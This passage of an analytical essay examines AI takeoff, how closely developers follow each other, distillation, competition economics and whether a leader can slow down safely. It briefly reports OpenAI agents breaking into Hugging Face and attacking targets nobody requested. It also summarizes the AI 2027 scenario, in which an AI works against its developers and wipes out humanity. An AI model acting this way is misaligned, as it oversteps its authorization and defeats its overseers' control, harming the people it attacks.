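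This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously. Most of that improvement came from later training, especially the training that produced reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, and he notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

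Something other than AI doing research could also explain the change in slope. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. A backlog of ideas and spare compute would produce a steep fall for a while, then a return to a slower one. More general measures show no matching break. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by differences in how much models benefit from writing longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

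The evidence on Anthropic is more informative about AI's own contribution. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it estimated that capability had risen about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

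The estimate is fairly uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

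The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this five months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, "AI 2027". The group now expects that a company will probably have AI systems good enough to replace even the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

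Skeptics think the Anthropic speedup may be a single step. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that this acceleration was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic was late to benefit fully from the same training methods, and the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's graph also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

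Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the test. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress throughout. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

Progress at Anthropic has likely accelerated, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The evidence on whether it will keep accelerating is much weaker, because METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are mostly secret. But even one doubling of the pace would double the gap between the leader and a follower whose lag in months stays the same. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, so a developer four months behind would trail by nearly 10 points. At half that pace, it would trail by about five.

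### Could the lag itself shrink?

We got a fixed four-month lag for Birch by assuming it had exactly the compute Alder had four months earlier. In practice, Birch might have more or less compute, and it might do its research with Alder's models instead of its own, since anyone with an account can rent a closed model to write code or plan experiments. We can adapt Gan's equation to these cases. In each one, Birch starts its takeoff four months after Alder, and we compare the two when Alder finishes at month 18.

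| Birch's compute | Model Birch uses for research | Birch's level | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Alder had four months earlier | Its own | 0.41 | 0.59 | 4 months |
| Same as Alder's | Its own | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.7 months |
| Same as Alder's | Alder's newest | 0.94 | 0.06 | 6 days |
| A tenth of Alder's | Its own | 0.12 | 0.88 | 11 months |
| A tenth of Alder's | Alder's newest | 0.30 | 0.70 | 6 months |

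The lag here is how long ago Alder was at Birch's current level. These calculations again use an illustrative model. They leave out distillation and copied ideas, which would help Birch, and the cost of renting Alder's model, which would hurt Birch.

If Birch has the same compute as Alder, it cuts its lag by more than half without copying anything. It reaches each level later than Alder did, when chips are more plentiful, so it passes through that level faster. Growing compute acts like the wind in Kokotajlo's example. If Birch can also use Alder's newest model, both developers get the same help with research and advance at the same rate. The gap then stays at 0.06 while the lag shrinks to days.

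With a tenth of Alder's compute, Birch falls further behind even when it can rent Alder's newest model. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are closer to this position. Even so, renting more than doubles the level Birch reaches. Open-weight models can similarly help developers weaker than Birch.

Even these figures may flatter a follower with little compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling a company's overall progress requires a much larger boost to its researchers. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so the methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally,

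rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the boost to labor is now about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report a boost of about twelvefold from internal models.

The same formula shows how automation could hurt a follower. Suppose Birch has as many human researchers as Alder but a tenth of the experiment compute. It makes discoveries at √0.1, or about 32%, of Alder's rate. Once AI does most of the research, labor needs compute too, because every copy of a model runs on chips. If Birch can run only a tenth as many copies of an equally good model, its rate falls to 10% of Alder's. Copying ideas could make up for some of this, but hiring good people would help much less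 than it does now.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho described the leaders' gains from running more of the best AIs as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expected these gains to grow within a few years, and thought they could then widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. If METR is right about Anthropic, that has happened sooner than he expected. Ho also quoted Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that Chinese AI may be falling further behind.

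The record since 2024 offers a rough test of how much progress is shared. If most of it were, the lag should have shrunk when the frontier's pace nearly doubled. Epoch AI's estimates fit a roughly constant lag, as we would expect if progress were not shared. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that catch-up times fell, which fits shared progress better. The estimates are too noisy to settle the matter, and neither set covers a period in which AI did most of the research.

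### What withholding a model does to followers

When a leader keeps its best model private, followers can't distill from it or use it to help with their research. The evidence on distillation suggests that losing distillation would slow followers but not stop them, since much of their models' ability comes from their own reinforcement learning. Losing the research help matters little when progress is slow but could matter a great deal later in a takeoff.

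Suppose Alder waits three months before offering each model to customers. On Gan's path, research with a three-month-old model is about 12% less productive than research with the newest one at month 6, and about 69% less productive at month 18. If Birch has a tenth of Alder's compute and relies on rented models, the delay lowers Birch's level at month 18 from 0.30 to 0.18. Birch would have reached 0.12 using only its own models, so the delay removes about two thirds of what it gains from renting.

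Real followers would lose less than this if another company sold a model nearly as good. Anthropic can't deprive Moonshot of a teacher or an assistant while OpenAI sells a comparable model, and neither can OpenAI while Anthropic sells one. Withholding models works best when every developer near the frontier does it, or when one developer is far ahead of the rest. Followers would also keep the open-weight models and any answers they had already collected.

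Withholding a model also loses the leader sales that could fund more compute, which was one of the objections to Kokotajlo's original argument. The leader can limit this loss by selling a weaker model and keeping the strongest for its own research. But a company that withholds a model because it can't control the model may also be reluctant to let it run experiments, in which case withholding would slow the leader as well as its followers.

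Hiding methods could matter as much as hiding models. Anthropic's redactions fit Kokotajlo's prediction that leading companies would disclose less, but OpenAI's decision to publish its loss record does not. Because the record is a set of scores, competitors can use it to see how fast OpenAI is improving, but not to learn how to do the same.

### Continuity across actors and continuity over time

A short lag is weak evidence that developers will stay close together during takeoff. They could stay close if followers had nearly as much compute as the leader and could use its newest models. But many followers now have far less compute, and the leaders have begun to keep their strongest models private. If progress accelerates under those conditions, the capability gap will probably widen even if followers remain only months behind.

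Followers also do little to make the frontier rise more smoothly. Suppose Alder jumps from 100 to 200 in one month, and Birch reaches 120, 150 and 180 over the following months. Birch's systems let people use and study levels that Alder skipped, but they don't make Alder's jump any less sudden. Christiano's case for gradual takeoff requires somebody to build a slightly worse version of a transformative system before the system itself, and a follower's version arrives after it.

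If leaders withhold their models, however, followers can make the public frontier look smoother than the internal one. On Gan's path, if Alder released nothing and Birch released everything immediately, the public frontier would rise smoothly to 0.41 at month 18, when Alder's internal model had reached 1. If Alder then released that model, the public frontier would jump from 0.41 to 1 in a day, more than half the takeoff, although nobody's research had jumped.

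## Do close followers make the whole field move faster?

Close followers could make the frontier rise faster, even if they don't make it rise more smoothly. They could hurry the leader, publish methods that the leader can use and give more researchers cheap models to work with. But cheap models also push prices down, which could leave the leader with less money for its next model, unless lower prices bring in enough new customers to make up the difference.

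### What happened after DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a useful test case because it surprised people, and several of the companies it threatened said publicly how they would respond. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2025) put the loss across American and European technology stocks at nearly $1 trillion.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition from DeepSeek. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes his posts, in which he promised that "we will pull up some releases". That week he also said OpenAI would make better models but have a smaller lead than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

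OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini on January 31 and Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, two days later. R1 can't have brought o3-mini forward by much, because OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned to release it around the end of January. OpenAI had given no date for Deep Research, so outsiders can't tell whether it came early. Altman also posted that OpenAI would keep following its research roadmap, which suggests that R1 changed the company's release dates more than its research.

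R1 may have made OpenAI more open. Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, but that changing this was not its highest priority. Two months later OpenAI said it would release an open-weight model, and it did in August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, thought DeepSeek was only part of the reason.

The largest technology companies kept spending on huge data centers despite investors' worries that cheap models would make them unnecessary. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $151 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024. Weeks after R1 came out, they forecast more than $320 billion for 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). A year later, the plans for 2026 came to about $630 billion, according to Angelo's *Big Tech’s $630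 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (2026).

R1 clearly didn't deter these companies from spending, but it may not have made them spend more either. Their spending had already grown by 63% in 2024 and was forecast to rise by about 30% in 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, was already public before the market reacted to R1. According to Constellation Research, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, though he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage.

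The frontier's pace also picked up too early for R1 to be the cause. On Epoch AI's index, the faster trend began around April 2024, nine months before R1 came out.

### More releases, or more progress?

Leading laboratories now release models about four times as often as they did in the early scaling era. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between releases fell from 213 days in that era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. Rivalry is one plausible reason. Another is that more of the improvement now comes from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. So a developer can release several improved versions of a model without pretraining a new one.

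More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, each release gains about 8 points when releases come every 213 days and about 2 points when they come every 51 days. In reality, the frontier's pace has roughly doubled while releases have become four times as frequent, so the average release now brings about half as much improvement. This estimate is rough because the eras don't line up exactly with the dates in Epoch AI's analysis.

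Releasing finished models sooner moves the public frontier forward only once. Suppose Alder used to hold each finished model for six months and now holds it for two. Customers get every model four months earlier, so the public frontier moves ahead by four months of progress and then advances at the same rate as before. Alder's internal frontier doesn't move unless getting income or feedback from customers earlier helps Alder do more research.

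### Learning from followers

Leaders use what followers publish, or at least say they intend to. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made advances Meta hoped to build into its own systems. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expected American laboratories to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they had not already discovered.

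How much this speeds up the frontier depends on how soon the leaders would have found the same methods. Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, was roughly what anyone should have expected. According to Data Center Dynamics, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models from the year before, which he counted as another factor of two. By that reckoning, a model of V3's quality should have cost about eight times less to train than those models. Amodei was playing down a competitor, but his reasoning is sound if the fourfold trend is right.

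On this view, a published method saves the leader time. Suppose Birch publishes a method that cuts training costs by 20%, and Alder, the leader, would have found it six months later. Alder trains more cheaply for those six months, but after that it is no better off than if it had found the method itself. Only a steady supply of such methods could keep the frontier moving faster.

Followers' research budgets also limit how much they can contribute. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about a seventh as much as Anthropic on research and training compute. If everything they learned had been new and useful to Anthropic, it would have been roughly like adding 14% to Anthropic's research compute. Other followers contribute too, and a good idea can be worth far more than it cost to find. But followers also spend much of their compute repeating what leaders have done.

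Open weights bring many more people into AI development. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they reduce the compute, capital and time needed to develop new applications. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone by August 2026. But these are adaptations of existing models, and a company that tunes Qwen to answer customers' questions contributes little to the frontier. Some of this activity surely produces ideas that the leaders can use, but the number of derived models is a poor measure of how many ideas it produces.

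Extra researchers help less if they all work on the same things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who compete on a shared benchmark. The benchmark can lead them to invest in the same capabilities, although developers with different strengths may still specialize. Ten laboratories chasing the same coding score could improve coding models quickly but neglect other work.

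### When copying discourages discovery

A close rival can reduce the leader's income and still give it more reason to innovate. Suppose Alder, an AI company with no serious competition, earns $10 billion a year, and a better model would raise that to $12 billion, a gain of $2 billion. Then a second company, Birch, matches Alder's current model, and Alder's income falls to $4 billion a year. A better model would bring it back to $10 billion, a gain of $6 billion.

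That extra income lasts only until Birch catches up again:

gain from the new model = extra income per year × lag in years − cost of development.

At $6 billion a year, a four-month lag is worth $2 billion to Alder. If the model costs $1 billion to develop, Alder should go ahead, but if it costs $3 billion, Alder would lose money. A shorter lag makes expensive projects harder to justify.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined the two effects in a model of an industry with two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When the firms are level, both do research to get ahead. A firm that is ahead does no research, because the model assumes that if it took another step, its rival could immediately copy its previous technology. The follower catches up through its own research or by copying, which requires no spending and happens at a rate h.

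Write π for the profit of a firm that is ahead, and Δ for the fraction of that profit that a level firm gains by getting ahead. Fiercer competition raises Δ because level firms then earn less. Each level firm makes advances at the rate

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and a follower catches up through its own research at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

Easier copying lowers n₀, because an advance pays off for less time. But it also makes the firms level more often, and in this model the frontier moves only when they are level. The frontier's pace is therefore

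pace = 2n₀ × (n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h),

where the fraction is the share of time that the firms are level. The table uses these equations with invented values, π = 0.5 and Δ = 0.75.

| Copying rate h | Share of time level | Research rate of each level firm | Frontier's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
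| 4 | 96% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A little copying speeds up the frontier by about a sixth, while a lot of copying halves its pace. The units are arbitrary, so we can't look up a lag of four months in the table. The model also assumes that the leader rests when it gets ahead, which is unrealistic for AI. An earlier version of the theory, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), doesn't make that assumption and allows gaps of any size. It produces much the same pattern. A little imitation almost always raises growth, except when competition is already close to its maximum, and a lot of imitation always lowers it.

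The 2005 paper also tested how competition affects innovation, using data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and competition as 1 minus the average profit margin. Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, a margin of about 5%, and then fell, forming an inverted U. The data also supported the model's prediction that fiercer competition widens the average technological gap between firms. Competitive pressure therefore wouldn't necessarily keep AI developers close together.

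We can't place AI companies on this curve by their profit margins. A company that spends twice its revenue has a margin of −100% and would score 2, although 1 means perfect competition. MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. We have to look more directly at prices, revenue and investment to tell which side of the curve AI is on.

### Who pays for the next model?

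Followers charge much less than leaders. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Some customers now pay for a leading model only where they need it. The coding company Cursor estimated that building a web browser would cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together.

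That month, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by about 80% and the price of the mid-range version by 20%, three weeks after launching them. It credited greater efficiency, though Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that Chinese models had increased the pressure. OpenAI didn't cut the price of its strongest version until August, when it took more than 20% off for three months. Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

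Prices would have fallen without followers, but probably more slowly. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Better chips and algorithms account for much of that drop. Followers also can't cut prices forever. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

Lower prices reduce the leader's revenue unless usage grows enough to make up the difference. After an 80% cut, customers have to use five times as much. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) model what happens when a cheaper competitor trains on the leader's outputs. Each user values a model at s × quality − price, where s is how much that user cares about quality, and buys the model with the higher value, or neither if both values are negative.

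Suppose s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Alder sells a model of quality 1 for 0.50. Half of all users buy it. Birch then distills a model of quality 0.5 and sells it at its most profitable price, 0.125. Alder keeps a quarter of all users and Birch gets half. Alder's income from users has halved, while the share of people using either model has risen from 50% to 75%. Sen and colleagues keep the quality of the leader's model fixed, so we can't learn from their analysis whether the leader would invest less in its next one.

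Cheap models have widened the use of AI. By August 2026, the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But a company that hosts an open-weight model usually pays the model's developer nothing, so even heavy use may not fund the follower's next model.

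The leaders still collected most of the money. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites a September 2026 estimate by the research firm Rhodium that China's main model businesses together earned about $10.7 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in October, though more slowly than before. Nick Patience argues in *Edition 15* (2026) of his newsletter that open-weight models can limit what the leaders charge without winning much of the market, which fits both the price cuts and the revenue figures.

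Price pressure may free up compute for research. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that competition makes the whole market move faster, and points out that OpenAI has halved its cost of running models. Anthropic used about 40% of its compute budget to serve customers in 2025. If a company with that split halved its serving costs and usage stayed the same, it could move 20% of its compute budget to research and training, raising their share by a third, from 60% to 80%. In practice, lower prices would increase usage, which would take up some of the freed compute.

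Frontier AI therefore seems to have been on the rising side of the inverted U in 2026, or near the top. Followers had driven prices down, but the leaders still took most of the revenue, and planned investment had almost doubled in a year. Much of that investment comes from companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, which earn large incomes elsewhere, so it could continue for a while even if selling models became unprofitable. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, because if followers began to match their best models within weeks, investors might stop paying for expensive training runs whose results anyone could soon get cheaply.

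### Telling followers apart from other causes

Close followers have a well-documented effect on prices and have probably brought some releases forward. The idea that they speed up frontier research is still mostly conjecture. Either growing compute or AI's help with research could explain faster progress on its own, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

Comparing fields could help separate these causes. Suppose Birch draws level with Alder in coding but stays far behind in physics. Over the next year, Alder's rate of progress rises from 10 points to 16 in coding and from 10 to 13 in physics. More compute could explain the 3-point rise that both fields share, and rivalry might explain the other 3 points in coding. But those 3 points may instead reflect AI helping more with coding research than with physics research. The case for rivalry would be much stronger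 if Alder's coding progress sped up only after an unexpected release from Birch, and Alder's use of compute and AI hadn't changed at the same time.

The leaders' own records would be better evidence. They could show whether rivalry speeds up research, so that laboratories finish training better models sooner, or only shortens the wait between training and release. A laboratory could also train the same model with and without a method that a follower had published, and measure how much compute the method saved. To work out the effect on pace, it would still have to estimate when its own researchers would have found the method.

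If Chinese developers suddenly stopped publishing weights and methods while the leaders' compute and use of AI kept growing as before, a slowdown at the frontier would suggest that these followers had been speeding up progress there. If progress continued at the same pace, their contribution was probably small.

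## Can a leader still slow down when followers are months behind?

A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in its newest model might want to stop making the model smarter until it has fixed the flaw. If rivals are only months behind, stopping could let one of them take the lead. Bostrom described this worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which first appeared in 2016, when nobody was selling access to a large language model.

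### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build something close to the best AI, and the leader is less far ahead.

A short lead is a problem if some safety work has to come last. The right way to control a system may depend on its details, in which case nobody can finish the controls until the rest of the system works. Bostrom supposes that designing, building and testing the controls would take another six months. A team less than six months ahead would lose its lead by doing this work, and perhaps its influence over what happens next.

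The argument also depends on a rival taking the lead when the careful team gives it up. Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of rivals near the frontier will contain at least one team willing to build superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), so at least one will probably go ahead. With three rivals, the chance that all hold back is about 73%.

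This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that rivals decide independently. If all ten respond to the same evidence or obey the same law, the chance that they all hold back could be as high as 0.9. The pool also includes only rivals whose lag is shorter than the leader's pause, because a developer that is a year behind can't overtake the leader during a six-month pause.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to safety measures that make an AI less effective. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with close rivals may not be able to accept the slowdown. A developer with a long lead could use the slower version for a while and work toward an agreement that stops anyone from launching the faster one. He also saw a benefit in close competition, which makes it harder for one small group to take control of the future.

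Open-weight models fit this argument only loosely, because weights give rivals a working model without the full recipe for making one. But the length of its lead limits how much the leader can slow down, and a closed follower can shorten that lead just as much as an open one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar point to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1. He said a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that whether its weights were public was mostly a red herring.

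### The lead as a budget

In the same interview, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options. On this view, a lead gives a country time for safety work, and we can work out how much.

Suppose Alder is four months ahead of Birch, and Birch keeps up its pace whatever Alder does. If Alder stops completely, Birch draws level after four months. If Alder continues at half speed, Birch gains half a month every month and needs eight months to draw level. In general,

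time until Birch draws level = lead ÷ (1 − s),

where s is Alder's speed as a fraction of its full speed. At three-quarters speed, Alder would stay ahead for 16 months.

Alder gives up exactly four months of progress in every case. The cases differ in how much calendar time its safety researchers get and which models they can study. At half speed, they have eight months instead of four, and they study new models along the way rather than the same one throughout.

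Alder probably can't use its whole lead to slow down, because it doesn't know how long the lead is. Published lags for 2026 range from one to ten months, and Alder can't see Birch's unreleased models. If Alder thinks its lead is between two and six months, it can be confident of staying ahead only if it stops for no more than two months.

A leader can also use up its lead only once. If Alder stops for four months and then restarts, it is level with Birch and has no lead left when the next problem comes up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which means choosing how fast to go and slowing down when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions.

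The timing of a slowdown therefore matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two is longer than almost any estimate of how far followers are behind, so no company could slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead.

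### What if the follower depends on the leader?

So far we have assumed that Birch keeps its pace after Alder stops. Now suppose that half of Birch's speed comes from copying Alder, by training on its models' answers or using its ideas. Birch still draws level after four months, because until then it can copy what Alder has already done. After that it has nothing left to copy and advances at half speed. At the end of a six-month pause, Birch is one month ahead instead of two.

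The table shows the result for other degrees of dependence. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that Alder returns to full speed after six months and copies nothing from Birch.

| Share of Birch's speed that comes from copying | Birch's lead after the pause | Time Alder then needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | Never does |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 6 months |
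| 50% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 75% | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| All | None | Already level |

How much a follower depends on the leader can matter as much as how far behind it is. A follower that depends entirely on Alder could be a week behind and still never overtake it, however long Alder paused. A fully independent follower eight months behind would overtake Alder during a nine-month pause. But even an entirely dependent follower can catch up during a pause, leaving Alder with no lead when it resumes.

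Alder can make a pause last longer by keeping its best work private. Suppose it is seven months ahead, and the last three months of that progress exist only in unreleased models that Birch can't copy. Birch covers the first four months at full speed and the last three at half speed, so it needs ten months instead of seven to catch up.

Nobody has measured how much real followers depend on leaders, but the earlier spending model gives a rough idea. In that model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is ten or eleven months behind if it copies nothing. If its actual lag is six months, copying and better methods save it four or five months. The leader could pause for six to eleven months before this follower caught up, depending on how much of the saving came from copying.

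Anthropic's statements imply that Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones. In a May 2026 essay on AI leadership, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories had stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Two months later, in Anthropic's position on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. If so, an American pause would remove one of the main things keeping Chinese developers close.

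In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This seems right, but followers also make progress on their own, so they would probably slow down rather than stop.

### How AI 2027 spends a two-month lead

The scenario "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is built around a leader's choice of whether to slow down. A fictional American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of DeepCent, a Chinese rival that has stolen the weights of one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest AI is working against them.

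The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using the AI because it fears losing its lead, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds safer ones whose reasoning people can read. The US government also moves most of the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain, which helps it stay competitive with DeepCent while it does this work.

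By this point in the scenario, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of ordinary progress. Each week of delay gives up about a year of that lead, but even the full two months is very little time for safety researchers to understand a new kind of mind.

The outcome depends heavily on the two-month lead, which is an assumption of the scenario. If OpenBrain were two years ahead, it could investigate for six months without much fear of DeepCent, but if it were only two weeks ahead, it probably couldn't rebuild its models and stay in front, even with extra compute. The scenario shows how the dilemma might arise, but it isn't evidence that a two-month lead would be enough.

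Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, now thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

### What developers say and do

Amodei's position has changed quickly. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that by June Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

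In September, Amodei called for the slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and attacked other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

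The only one of these steps that Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting the evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't directly slow research. Amodei wanted other companies to take part in limiting the pace, and he said this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This fits Bostrom's argument well, since the step Anthropic offered to take alone would delay it little.

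Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further that November but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also proposed that American law make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help improve later ones, with a government agency able to extend the wait.

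Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei said it could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It says that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not commit themselves or their employers to slowing down. The statement doesn't mention China or open-weight models by name, though one signatory commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together.

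Four days earlier, a group of companies had published a letter defending open-weight models and also distillation, which it calls a widely used technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed the letter later, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement on pacing. Supporting both documents is not contradictory, but open weights and distillation are two of the ways followers shorten the lead a company would need to slow down.

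Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. In its own statement, Amodei said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build a stronger model than the United States, whether or not that government published the weights. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army and security services. But he thought open-weight models could carry a higher risk of misuse, and he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

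On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. These measures concern how companies supervise their work, not how fast they develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies at the White House meeting were all American, so the accord puts no limits on Moonshot or DeepSeek.

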